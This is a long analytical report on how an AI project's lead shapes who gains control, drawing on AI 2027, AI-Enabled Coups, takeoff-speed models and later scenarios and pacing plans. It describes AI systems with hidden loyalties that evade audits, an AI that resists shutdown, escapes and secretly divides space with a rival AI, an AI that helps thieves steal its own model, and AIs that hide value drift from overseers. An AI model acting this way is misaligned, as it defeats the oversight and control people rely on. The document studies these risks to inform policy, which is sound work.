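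AI 2027 considers both outcomes plausible and gives no probabilities. A member who favours democracy might alert Congress. Congress could do little against a united committee with every AI on its side, but it would have real influence if the committee were split. But some members may be ambitious, and others may fear that investigators with superintelligent help would uncover their past crimes. Superintelligence could also offer them a peaceful and almost certain way to take over. By 2030 the members probably all know who has won, even if the public doesn't.

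Disagreement within the committee is therefore the only check left, and it may not last. Under the definition used here, control in the slowdown ending is concentrated as soon as the committee can defeat any outside challenge, even if it never misuses that power. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander expects the ruling group to be too divided for a crushing dictatorship, but he thinks "technofeudalism" would be a fair name for its rule. In its short version of the scenario, the AI Futures Project calls the outcome a committee takeover and adds that the committee "thankfully" uses its power in a way that is largely good for the world.

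### Neither ending is a recommendation

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the race ending because it seemed the most plausible continuation. They then looked for a more hopeful ending from roughly the same starting point, which was harder because the situation was already bad, according to a note from the AI Futures Project. They think the vote to slow down is better than the vote to race, but they don't endorse many of the other decisions in either ending. They think the hopeful ending depends on luck, "virtuous people winning power struggles", and optimistic assumptions about alignment.

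Some readers consider those assumptions far too optimistic. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the race ending the only realistic one and finds "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the other. In that other ending, OpenBrain takes about three months to solve a problem that, according to the scenario, would take hundreds of the best human researchers many years without AI. If that is impossible, the committee never gets an AI it can command, and it hardly matters who its members are.

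According to Axios' *First look* (2026), a later essay by Larsen's group recommends an international deal and a slowdown that the United States and China can verify. Under this plan, several companies in several countries would move slowly towards superintelligence over perhaps a decade. Such a deal would give OpenBrain time for safety work without requiring it to take its rivals' computers first.

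## How large a lead a seizure of power would need

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a committee gains control partly because the government closes the rival companies. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider whether an even smaller group, or one person, could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. They worry most about the heads of AI companies, heads of state and military officials.

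"AI-Enabled Coups" assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy, hacking and weapons design, which is far beyond what existed when it was written. It doesn't say how many months ahead a project would have to be to seize power. It argues that the risk is much higher if one project is alone at the front, but still serious if several companies are about equally capable.

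Plotters need only enough power to defeat the people who actually resist, which can be less than a decisive strategic advantage. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. Plotters with a lead too short to overpower another country might therefore still be able to overpower their own government.

### Loyal AI, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues describe three routes to a coup, and a lead over other AI projects matters much more for some than for others.

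As Aschenbrenner feared, a leader could replace soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order, with AI systems that obey only him. The AI would have to be good enough to do their jobs, and the army or government would have to adopt it, but no AI project would need a lead over the others. A president could buy the systems from any capable company, or from several. The risk depends on whether the systems put his orders above the law.

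A short lead over foreign rivals probably makes a seizure of power using military robots more likely. Davidson and colleagues expect military competition to push armies towards automation, and a crisis could lead them to skip safeguards. An American government two years ahead of China would have more time to check whom its robots obey than one two months ahead.

AI systems could also have *hidden loyalties*, like those some of OpenBrain's leaders consider in *AI 2027*. The most likely beneficiary is an executive of the company that built them. The company's lead over its domestic rivals matters because auditors whose own AI is much weaker than the company's might miss the loyalty. If the company has close rivals, their systems can help with the audit, and the army can buy from several suppliers whose systems monitor one another.

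Close rivals can do little to audit the leading company's models if it does not let them inspect those models. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. Teams that could see the training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model failed. So auditors' access may matter as much as the size of the lead.

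The remaining route is exclusive access, in which a few people have much better AI than everyone else and use it to gain power. This route depends most directly on a lead, and it is the only one for which Davidson and colleagues say how long the lead might be. They say that once AI has fully automated AI research, a four-month lead could mean a gap in capability as large as the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, which came out about three years apart.

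But company insiders can have exclusive access to unreleased models even when their company has no lead over others. Legislators, judges and journalists normally have only the released models. Anthropic finished developing Claude 3.5 Sonnet by March 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 and had still not released it in April 2025. Insiders were therefore three or four months ahead of the public, even if another company was equally advanced. During a takeoff, two equally advanced companies could still check each other, but people who had to rely on released models could not effectively check either one.

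The number of insiders may also fall. Many researchers need the best models for their work today, but once AI does that work, executives could keep access to themselves, perhaps citing security.

Davidson and colleagues expect fewer companies to remain at the frontier, because the cost of developing the best models rises about 2.5-fold a year and the first company to automate its research may extend its lead. They also report evidence against this, which they consider weaker. More than twenty groups have trained near-frontier models since 2020, compared with four in the previous two decades, and the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year. This evidence makes a long domestic lead look less inevitable.

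### How much a four-month lead could be worth

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how quickly AI would improve after a company fully automates its research. They start from the point where the company can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume its computing power stays constant from then on, so all further progress comes from AI improving its own software.

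Three parameters largely determine the result.

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress, compared with 2020–24 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r): how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

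The AI workforce does 900 times as much thinking as the human researchers did, but the median speed-up is only eightfold, because experiments still need chips and extra researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work.

The value of r determines whether progress then accelerates or slows down. Davidson and Houlden count any improvement that is as useful as running twice as many AI copies as one doubling of software. The time from one doubling to the next changes as follows:

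next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p measures how much adding more researchers at once helps, with a median of 0.3. If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the one before. At r's median of 1.2, each of the first few doublings takes only about 3% less time than the last (own arithmetic). As the software approaches its limits, r falls to zero and progress stops.

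The estimate of r is fragile. It starts at 1.4, which Epoch AI derived from image-recognition software. Davidson and Houlden raise it to about 4, because better training makes models more capable as well as cheaper and because developers improve models after their main training. They then lower it to 1.2, mostly because improvements would be harder to find for a company with a fixed stock of chips. Slightly different adjustments would put r below 1, in which case the explosion would slow down from the start.

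Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with values drawn from these ranges. They expressed the results in years of total AI progress at recent rates, including progress that normally comes from additional computing power.

| Progress, at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years or more | About 60% | About 40% |
| Ten years or more | About 20% | About 10% |

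They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't trust the exact numbers. They still conclude from it that AI could easily progress more than three times as fast as now for a year, and possibly more than ten times as fast, but not thirty times as fast unless AI research changes fundamentally.

If a company automates its research four months before its nearest rival, then when the rival starts, the company is ahead by whatever it has gained in those months. By the four-month estimates, there is a 40% chance that it has gained at least three years of ordinary progress and a 10% chance that it has gained at least ten. Davidson therefore thinks the outcome described by the comparison with GPT-2 and ChatGPT is somewhat less likely than not. *AI-Enabled Coups* takes its 40% from his then unpublished work on the same question, so the comparison isn't independent support for the model.

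The table below applies the same formula to other leads. It shows how much ordinary progress the leader has made by the time its rival automates research, with every input except the initial speed-up set to its median (own calculation).

| Lead when research is automated | Initial speed-up of 2 | Initial speed-up of 8 | Initial speed-up of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 4 months | 18 months |
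| 2 months | 2 months | 9 months | 32 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 18 months | 43 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 26 months | 47 months |
| 12 months | 13 months | 39 months | 51 months |

If software progress speeds up by a factor of 2, a lead is worth hardly more than it is today, because the faster software progress only makes up for the missing growth in computing power. With a speed-up of 32, a one-month lead is worth a year and a half of progress at today's pace. At that speed, doubling the lead from six months to twelve adds only four months of progress, because the leader is already running into the limits of software.

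These advantages do not last. In the median case, a four-month lead equals about 18 months of ordinary progress when the rival starts. If the rival follows the same path, the gap shrinks to about seven months a year after the leader started, and to less than four months by month 16 (own calculation). A group that relied on its superior AI to seize power would have to act within a few months or stop the rival from catching up.

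*AI 2027* assumes a faster explosion than this. Davidson and Houlden estimate that it fits about six years of progress into eight months, and their own model gives roughly a 20% chance of an even faster explosion. They also mention that Erdil and Barnett doubt a software-driven explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold. If they are right, the explosion would give the leader at most about one year of ordinary progress, however long its lead was.

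None of this shows how large a lead, in years of AI progress, a coup would need. Estimating that would require knowing how well a government with older AI could resist a group with newer AI, and there are no cases to learn from.

### A dictator with a lead of three to six months

In October 2025, Alex Kastner wrote a scenario in which OpenBrain's chief executive does become a dictator. The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* uses the timeline of *AI 2027* and adds several premises:

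- AI systems end up with the goals their developers give them.
- Nobody can reliably check what those goals are.
- One company has "a commanding lead".
- The head of that company wants power and takes it when he can.

In Kastner's scenario, OpenBrain is three to six months ahead of its American rivals in early 2028. Kastner includes this lead because it would be harder for one group to act against the government and the rest of society if several teams were close together. OpenBrain's AIs have been secretly loyal to its chief executive since August 2027, and he eventually rules from behind a powerless president. China still has its own, weaker superintelligence, and negotiates with him over how to divide the Earth and space.

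OpenBrain's lead helps him in two ways. His rivals suspect him and use their own AIs to audit OpenBrain's, but those AIs are weaker and find nothing. When the government decides to combine the American projects, OpenBrain is the obvious company to build on, and the merger leaves no domestic rival that could catch up.

The merger may matter more than the length of the lead. The government and the army adopt OpenBrain's AI widely only in late 2028, more than a year after the AIs become loyal to the chief executive. A rival six months behind in early 2028 could have reached OpenBrain's early-2028 level by the middle of that year, and might then have discovered the hidden loyalty. The government agrees to the merger because it fears China, so the chief executive benefits if domestic rivals are far behind while China is close.

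The lead also doesn't explain how he gets control of the AIs. That happens inside OpenBrain, where oversight is weak, and it could happen in a company with no lead. The AI Futures Project thinks a government that took the danger seriously should be able to prevent it.

Members of the group guess that there is a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive becomes dictator, assuming that AI itself does not take over. They don't say how this chance depends on the size of the lead. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* was more doubtful, and guessed with low confidence that secretly loyal AI would make success at most ten times as likely, which might still leave the chance small.

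### A close race with a lead of one month

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from a much shorter domestic lead. In early 2027, OpenBrain is one month ahead of two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. DeepCent is more than six months behind until it steals one of OpenBrain's models.

This time OpenBrain loses. When researchers find signs that its best AI is working against them, the president orders OpenBrain's AI and Elaris's AI to test each other. He then shuts down OpenBrain's AI and sells most of the company's computing power to Elaris, which has already absorbed NeuroMorph. Close US allies get limited votes on the committee that oversees the merged project, including votes on anything that might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage.

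No one person or company ends up in control, but OpenBrain's AI escapes and allies itself with DeepCent's AI, and the two secretly obtain rights to three quarters of space. Elaris's AI manages the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies, and an American-led world government eventually forms.

The short lead explains some of this. The president can shut down OpenBrain's AI because he has another one to use, and the AI testing it is good enough to recognise what is wrong with it. But the human experts find the test results ambiguous, and by then OpenBrain's lead has grown, although the AI Futures Project does not say by how much.

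The scenario also differs from *AI 2027* in that alignment is slightly easier, the government is more competent, and OpenBrain's AI resists being shut down. Any of these differences might explain why nobody becomes dictator. Kokotajlo thought the sequence of crisis and treaty was a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises.

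Its author also expects a close race to make companies release powerful models sooner, since they need customers and investors. The public would then better understand what AI can do and watch the companies more closely. Faster releases would also reduce insiders' advantage over everyone else, which a small gap between companies does not do by itself.

### If armies and governments adopt AI slowly

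Some critics regard AI as a normal technology that will take decades to spread. Organisations have to change their procedures, retrain staff and satisfy regulators, and they are especially careful where mistakes can kill people. Robots and weapons also require factories. If an army needs ten years to automate, a company's four-month lead will have disappeared long before the army depends on AI.

Davidson and colleagues reply that competition could force armies to move quickly. They also argue that a coup does not require a fully automated army, since a small force has often been enough when the rest of the army did not intervene. They add that exclusive access could be dangerous even if the government had not yet adopted AI.

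Slow adoption affects the three routes differently. A leader who replaces his staff with loyal AI doesn't need a lead, so slow adoption only delays him, although it also gives courts and legislatures time to write rules. Hidden loyalties become harder to exploit if rivals have years to catch up and look for them. Slow adoption makes exclusive access much less useful if the plotters have to build factories, but perhaps not if strategic advice and persuasion are enough.

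Slow adoption could even widen the gap between an AI company and its overseers. The company can use its newest model the day it is finished. A legislature that takes three years to approve a new system for its own use would be overseeing the company with tools three years out of date, even if no AI company were ahead of the others.

### Rivals who act before the lead matures

Aschenbrenner expected that a rival falling behind would have a strong incentive to disable the leader's data centres. If every major power could do this, a lead might never turn into dominance, and the threat alone might deter anyone from trying to dominate.

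To sabotage the leading project, a rival has to notice the danger, decide what to do and act before the lead becomes decisive. It could probably do that in two years, but perhaps not in two months. A short lead could therefore leave the leader safer from sabotage than a long one, provided takeoff is fast enough for a short lead to be decisive.

The rival may also not know how far ahead the leader is. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2025 that companies did not have to publicly disclose what their internal models could do. The leader could also protect itself with its better AI, or lengthen its lead by sabotaging its rivals.

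In the one-month scenario, such an attack comes in December 2027, when an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States, which has only just regained the lead from China, destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but then agrees to a treaty, mainly because Elaris's AI advises it to. The Iranian strike alone would not have stopped the American project.

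Sabotage is also a poor defence against a coup at home. A foreign government might not learn of the coup in time, or might prefer to make a deal with the new ruler, as China does in Kastner's scenario.

A fast takeoff makes a lead of a few months valuable, but it also leaves anyone plotting to seize power very little time to check whether the AI is loyal to them. The AI Futures Project points out that an AI helping an executive seize power looks the same from the outside as an AI using the executive for its own ends. An ambitious executive who understood this might decide not to try.

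### One Western project or several

Merging the leading Western projects would immediately create a very long domestic lead. Davidson and colleagues write that a government which centralises AI development could give its project a lead of "many years", though they don't give a calculation. The idea has official support. In 2024, a US congressional commission called for an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

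Besides ending the race between the companies, a merger could allow more spending on safety and better protection against theft. But nobody outside the project would have AI good enough to audit it. The government and the army would depend on a single supplier, so a hidden loyalty or a security flaw could affect all their systems at once. A project without competitors would also have less reason to share its best models.

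Davidson and colleagues find the trade-offs of a merger complex, but think the risk of a coup counts against it. They would avoid a merger unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

Whether a merger would relieve the pressure to race depends on how far the United States leads foreign projects. If China is two years behind, a merged project could slow down without being overtaken, but so could separate American companies if they reached an agreement. If China is two months behind, the merged project would still have to hurry, although its combined computing power would help it pull ahead. In that case, the United States would have given up its domestic checks without gaining much time for caution, at least at first.

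Protection against theft is a stronger argument for merging companies, but governments can also demand better security from separate companies. In the one-month scenario, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the security teams of all three American companies without merging them. It does so only after China has stolen one model, and the added staff do not prevent a second theft, in which OpenBrain's own AI secretly helps the thieves.

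If a government does centralise AI development, Davidson and colleagues want legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee the project, and no single official to have too much power. They prefer a partnership with private companies to nationalisation, and would let several companies adapt and sell the project's systems. This would give more people access to the best AI. But an army that bought from five of these companies would still depend on one model, and all five products could inherit any hidden loyalty it had.

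## Scenarios and plans since late 2025 that treat the lead as a variable

Kokotajlo, Davidson and their colleagues mostly took a lead as given and asked who would end up in control. Since late 2025, several writers have asked how a company or government could change the lead. It could use up the lead on safety work, lengthen it by holding the follower back, or deliberately let the follower catch up.

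### How much time each plan gets out of a lead

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, sorted the possible situations into Plans A to D by how much time the leading project could spend on safety. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (Romeo, 2025) sums up each plan in a line. Romeo Dean, who forecast computing power for *AI 2027*, posted the story under his first name. The last column of the table is this report's interpretation.

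| Plan | What happens | Time gained for safety by slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China agree to slow down | As long as the agreement lasts |
| B | The United States holds China back so that it can slow down too | The lead, stretched by however much China slows |
| C | The leading company is willing to use up its lead, but no more | At most the lead |
| D | The leading company or companies refuse to slow down | None |

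The length of the lead matters most for safety under Plan C, where a company two months ahead can pause development for two months. Under Plan D, a longer lead does not make the company more cautious, though it still adds to the company's power.

Plan B is difficult because sabotage must slow the follower drastically to gain much time. If the leader pauses with a lead of L months and sabotage cuts the follower to a fraction q of its former speed, the follower needs L / q months to catch up. The cyberattacks in *AI 2027* extend a two-month lead to only 2.7 months. To extend it to a year, the United States would have to cut China's speed by five sixths (own arithmetic), and China would surely notice and retaliate.

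### Why America wins a fast takeoff and China a slow one

Romeo wrote his story in three days and says it isn't very well researched, but he considers it very close to his central expectation. In the story, coding is fully automated in January 2033, almost six years later than in *AI 2027*. The story then splits into two branches that differ in how fast takeoff is.

In the fast branch, an American company automates coding two months before two of its American rivals. Within about a month, its AI is as good as the best human researchers at choosing what to try. The AI and its successor turn out to have goals of their own, but the staff still get useful research out of them, including algorithms that are about 1,000 times more data-efficient.

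The company then waits two months (one month, according to one of the story's headings) before training a system with these algorithms, while it works out how to teach the system to love humans. By July it fears that other companies have found or stolen the method, so it goes ahead, and by the end of the summer it has a superintelligence. This is Plan C in practice, since the company has used at least half, and perhaps all, of its two-month lead.

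The superintelligence loves humans at first, but its values drift. It spreads through the galaxy and, about a century later, takes the solar system as well.

A longer delay might not have prevented the drift in the AIs' values. Kokotajlo did not find the drift convincing as Romeo described it, and suggested instead that the AIs might live through a century of their own history in less than a calendar year and end up with very different values. Partway through, they would foresee this change and decide not to tell anyone. Safety tests before release would struggle to catch the change because it would not have happened yet.

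Romeo doesn't say how many months behind China is in this branch. Chinese spies get the exact algorithms and code, but the American company has trained its coding AI for more than six months on data from its users. China can't quickly repeat that training, and it has no fast way to steal the finished model until the company deploys it around the world. Secrecy therefore protects the lead over China, but the public sees the most capable systems late.

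In the slow branch, AI systems learn on the job, so progress depends on how widely a country uses them and how well its AIs and researchers choose experiments. China has more robots and researchers, and by early 2034 it also makes more AI chips. American companies spend two to three times as much on chips, but Chinese companies pay a fifth of the price and so get roughly twice as much computing power (own arithmetic).

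When the United States realises it may lose, it sabotages Chinese AI companies more openly. China responds by blockading Taiwan, which cuts the American supply of new AI chips by 40%, and by using its spies inside American companies. In June 2035 China has a superintelligence, and the United States is four months behind.

In this scenario, a four-month lead is decisive. The superintelligence takes charge of nearly a billion robots and builds an economy that doubles every month, or grows sixteenfold over the four months (own calculation). It sabotages American training runs and sets up air defences that can stop nuclear missiles, and the United States surrenders.

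In Aschenbrenner's argument, a lead of a few months looked weak against nuclear weapons because the drones and interceptors would take time to build. Romeo avoids this problem by giving China robots before superintelligence. The same four-month lead would be much less useful to a country that still had to build its first robot factories.

In the story, China's leaders keep control of their AI and use it to control the world. They keep 90% or 95% of the galaxies (the story gives both figures), and most people live freely under a Chinese police force run by AI. Control is still concentrated, however generous the rulers are. Romeo tentatively considers this the most likely result of such a Chinese victory. Kokotajlo thinks it plausible but worries about much worse outcomes.

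Romeo pairs the outcomes this way because of takeoff speed, not because he thinks China is inherently better at controlling AI. The United States starts with more computing power, so it probably wins if takeoff is fast, but speed also makes AI harder to control. A slow takeoff gives China time to catch up on chips and use its robots, and gives everyone more time to solve alignment.

In this scenario, the lead has little to do with who keeps control of their AI. The American company delays for up to two months but still fails to keep control, because it had just switched to a new kind of system. China puts about half its resources into safety for two months and succeeds, because its systems still use a familiar kind of neural network, to which a decade of safety research still applies.

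The Chinese victory depends on how soon China can make advanced chips with its own machines. In Romeo's story, China is about 15 years behind the Dutch company ASML in 2023 and catches up by early 2034. After talking to experts, he decided this was too fast, and he now puts the chance of progress at least that fast at about 30%. If China takes longer, the United States might stay ahead even in a slow takeoff.

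### Can export controls buy one or two years?

Romeo lets the foreign lead depend on the speed of takeoff, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats it mainly as a matter of American policy. Its *2028* (May 2026) describes two scenarios. If the government tightens export controls on chips and stops Chinese companies from copying American models, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and the lead is growing. If it doesn't, Chinese models are only a few months behind.

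Anthropic says the current lead is "at least several months" but calls such estimates uncertain. Measured in months, the bad scenario is therefore not much worse than the present. But Anthropic expects AI to be far more powerful by 2028, so the same few months would matter much more.

Anthropic does not show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months. It does cite comparisons of computing power, which one can convert into time by assuming, as before, that effective compute grows tenfold a year. One study estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if controls were tighter, which corresponds to a lead of 12 months. Another analysis expects Huawei to produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027, which corresponds to leads of 17 and 20 months (own arithmetic).

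All three results fall within Anthropic's range, but they are probably too high. They are based on comparisons of whole countries or chipmakers rather than single projects, and the same method put OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek at the end of 2024 at about twice its real size. In response to such objections, Anthropic argues that a company with more chips can also run more experiments and find better algorithms, so its advantage should grow over time.

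Its explanation for the small gap today is that Chinese companies get around the controls:

- Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China.
- According to the *Financial Times*, Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This is legal, because American export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The House of Representatives passed a bill to change this in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate has not passed it.
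- Chinese companies use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the answers of American models and train their own models on them, a technique called *distillation*.

There is fairly good evidence, some of it from China, that these loopholes help Chinese companies. Executives there have complained about a lack of chips, and a former ByteDance researcher described distillation as a shortcut. It is much less clear that closing the loopholes would add a year or more to the lead. Chinese companies also have talented researchers, cheap electricity and plenty of data, as Anthropic acknowledges.

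Anthropic has a commercial interest here. It competes with Chinese companies, and it wants the government to restrict their access to chips, punish them for copying its models and promote exports of American AI. Others can check its claims about chip production and court cases, but not yet its forecast for 2028.

Anthropic also argues that a close race makes companies and governments less cautious, and doubts that a Chinese project in the lead would be as careful as an American one. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

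In Anthropic's good scenario, the few companies at the frontier are all American. As in Aschenbrenner's plan, their lead over foreign rivals leaves time for caution only if they can agree to slow down. Anthropic doesn't say how far apart the companies are or how they would reach an agreement.

The scenario is also vague about control. In it, democracies set the rules, and China does not match an American model released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years would be militarily decisive, while Anthropic mentions only deterrence, bargaining power and "breathing room". Like Aschenbrenner, the company warns that AI could free authoritarian rulers from depending on human enforcers, but it does not say who would stop an American president or chief executive from using the same systems.

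Several writers dispute the value of winning. *Please don't win the AI race* imagines the roles reversed, with China's released models about six months ahead. In this scenario, American officials can't tell how far ahead China is, because its projects are increasingly secretive and few informants remain. The essay concludes that pushing to win is a blunder even if the winner's AI stays under control. China would be in the same position as those officials in 2028 if it faced Anthropic's 12-to-24-month lead, with no better way of knowing what the Americans intended.

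RAND suggests that a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI may still overtake the winner in the long run if AI causes a lot of disruption and the country adopts it later but manages the risks well. Anthropic partly agrees that being first is not enough, since in its bad scenario China gains an advantage by putting slightly weaker models to use faster. Both arguments are much weaker if a few months' lead is enough to overpower everyone else, as it is in Romeo's story.

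### Letting the followers catch up

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a plan that would give up the American lead altogether. *AI 2040* describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this plan, which it calls Plan A, and wrote it as a year-by-year scenario to test whether it would work. Timewell lists the alternatives that the document sketches: sabotaging China (Plan B), using some of the lead for safety (Plan C), racing at full speed (Plan D) and halting indefinitely (Plan S).

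Kokotajlo explained the reasoning in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He expects projects will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and may have to restart some training runs with a different design. A smart AI with the wrong goals might also hide them until it no longer needed to, so developers can't rely on fixing each failure as it appears. He thinks alignment will probably take more than a year, and is not sure even a decade would be enough.

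If he is right, no lead in any of these scenarios is long enough. A two-month lead would run out almost at once, and even 24 months, the top of Anthropic's range, might be too short. The time would have to come from an agreement that stops both the leader and the follower.

Plan A has four principles:

1. Buy time by preventing an intelligence explosion and letting AI improve at a more ordinary pace.
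2. Make AI research completely transparent.
3. Spread AI widely, so that other companies and countries reach the frontier.
4. Keep the progress reversible in case the agreement fails.

Kokotajlo thinks the third principle follows from the first two. The two governments set a ceiling on how capable AI systems may be, and only raise it together. If China is nine months behind when the leader reaches the ceiling, and keeps up its pace, it catches up nine months later. Published research should shorten that time. The domestic lead disappears in the same way, because every American company can reach the ceiling too.

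Transparency would also close the gap between insiders and everybody else. Kokotajlo told Axios that the companies would publish "everything but the model weights". They could no longer build an internal lead in secret, and outsiders could see what goals a company gives its AI. *Total research transparency would be nice* treats this openness as central to the plan, because the two countries would decide what to allow based on research that both can see.

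By the mid-2030s, AI systems match the best human experts, and the countries pause at that level to work on alignment. Several companies in several countries sell roughly equivalent systems. Kokotajlo compares them to regulated food products with an ingredients label, and thinks no company could then use an army of AIs to manipulate an election.

He gives two reasons why the leading country might agree to this. First, he thinks it more likely than not that, under current conditions, the AIs would turn on their makers, whereas nuclear weapons rarely threaten the country that owns them. Second, a president can't use nuclear weapons to become dictator at home, but might be able to do so with superintelligence. So Americans who fear their own government or companies have a reason to want the deal, even if they expect to beat China.

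Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that an "enforced tie" would favour China because it is losing the race. Anthropic also expects talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead, but it wants to keep that lead, while the AI Futures Project wants to trade it for an agreement. China has more reason to accept that trade than to negotiate about safety while staying a year or two behind.

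The argument would fail if China thought it was about to overtake the United States. In the slow branch of Romeo's story, the United States would want the tie by 2034, but China might refuse it.

### What could break the tie

Neither government trusts the other, so each has to be able to check that the other isn't cheating. Only a few companies design and manufacture advanced AI chips, and the plan would have them send new chips only to licensed data centres, where inspectors from both countries would monitor what the chips do. The two governments would find existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres, which are hard to hide. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

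According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project expects this to account for 98.5% of existing chips. It assumes China hides the other 1.5% and uses them to build the most dangerous AI it can. The group calculates that the hidden project would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage. This is one reason the plan aims for superintelligence by about 2040 instead of waiting as long as possible.

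The estimate depends heavily on algorithms improving slowly. A country with 1.5% of its chips left would need algorithms about 67 times as efficient to match what it could do with all of them when the deal began. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, that would take less than four years (own rough arithmetic). Progress would probably be slower, because the hidden project would have few chips for experiments and the plan also tries to slow algorithmic research. But the hidden project could read everything that others publish.

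Readers raised a similar problem in the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. One argued that open research will probably lead to an algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, which would make monitoring data centres useless. He would rather let only vetted researchers see advanced work, and place Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones.

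Another reader objected that both governments would then know the dangerous algorithm and could each run it in secret. One of the plan's authors added that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Neither openness nor secrecy adequately deals with such a breakthrough, because openness would spread the algorithm to everyone and secrecy would leave two governments able to break the agreement undetected.

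A breakdown of the deal would be especially dangerous because the lead would be gone. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with no gap to the runner-up takes no precautions. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the racers would also have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as before the deal, so everything would happen faster. His answer is the fourth principle, under which, if the deal collapses, the two sides destroy the data centres built since it began.

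That would bring back roughly the old amount of computing power, but not the old American lead, because China would have spent years at the same level. The United States would be worse off than if it had never signed, at least from the point of view of a government that cares mainly about winning. Each side would also have to trust the other to destroy its own new data centres just as the agreement was collapsing.

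Unequal economic growth could end the tie even if the AI systems stayed equal. Alexander notes that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, America's would be nine times larger after ten years, and America could easily crush China. The plan therefore also limits growth by confining the fastest growth to special zones that all parties monitor.

The plan avoids a single winner because many companies and countries have the same AI, but the American and Chinese governments decide together when to raise the ceiling. Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". The two governments can check each other as long as they disagree, much like the members of the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*. If they agreed to act at everyone else's expense, they would be hard to stop.

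Around 2040, once researchers are very sure that the AI systems are aligned, governments would give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons and coups, while human leaders would continue to decide ordinary policy. A check built into the AI would then replace the check that a rival provides, which works only if alignment has succeeded. A hidden loyalty in these systems would be much worse than one in a system that several competitors were still inspecting.

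One reader of the announcement doubted that private companies would still be there to share the frontier. He argued that politicians who came to believe in superintelligence would take over the companies, and that politicians who didn't would have no reason to make a deal with China. The United States already has laws it could use for a takeover. Under Plan A, a takeover would end the tie among American companies but leave the United States tied with China.

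The authors think there is only a 5% to 20% chance that anything like Plan A will happen. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe. He prefers Plan A because he thinks every alternative is worse.

### Slowing down at home first

Since July, much of the debate has been about what the United States could do before it has an agreement with China. That month, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by AI Futures Project in August, makes tentative proposals for pacing within the United States. It uses "pacing" to mean controlling when companies in a given jurisdiction develop AI above a certain level of capability.

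Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One measure he mentions would require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and development. Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* had the leading company using half of its computing power for training and experiments by the third quarter of 2027. The limit would cut that share by a factor of 2.5. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, research would slow to about 63% of its speed without the limit (own arithmetic).

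A rule like this applies to all American companies at once, so none of them has to give up its lead over the others to be careful. That removes the problem in Anthropic's good scenario, where the companies have time to slow down but no reason to trust one another. But the rule may use up the American lead over foreign projects.

Kokotajlo thinks the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down than it seems, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. If the United States moved at half speed for a year, a fully independent China would gain six months on it. If half of China's progress came from copying American work, China would slow down too and gain only three months. If all of it did, China would gain nothing. These figures are this report's own arithmetic and ignore the delay before an American slowdown affects what China can copy.

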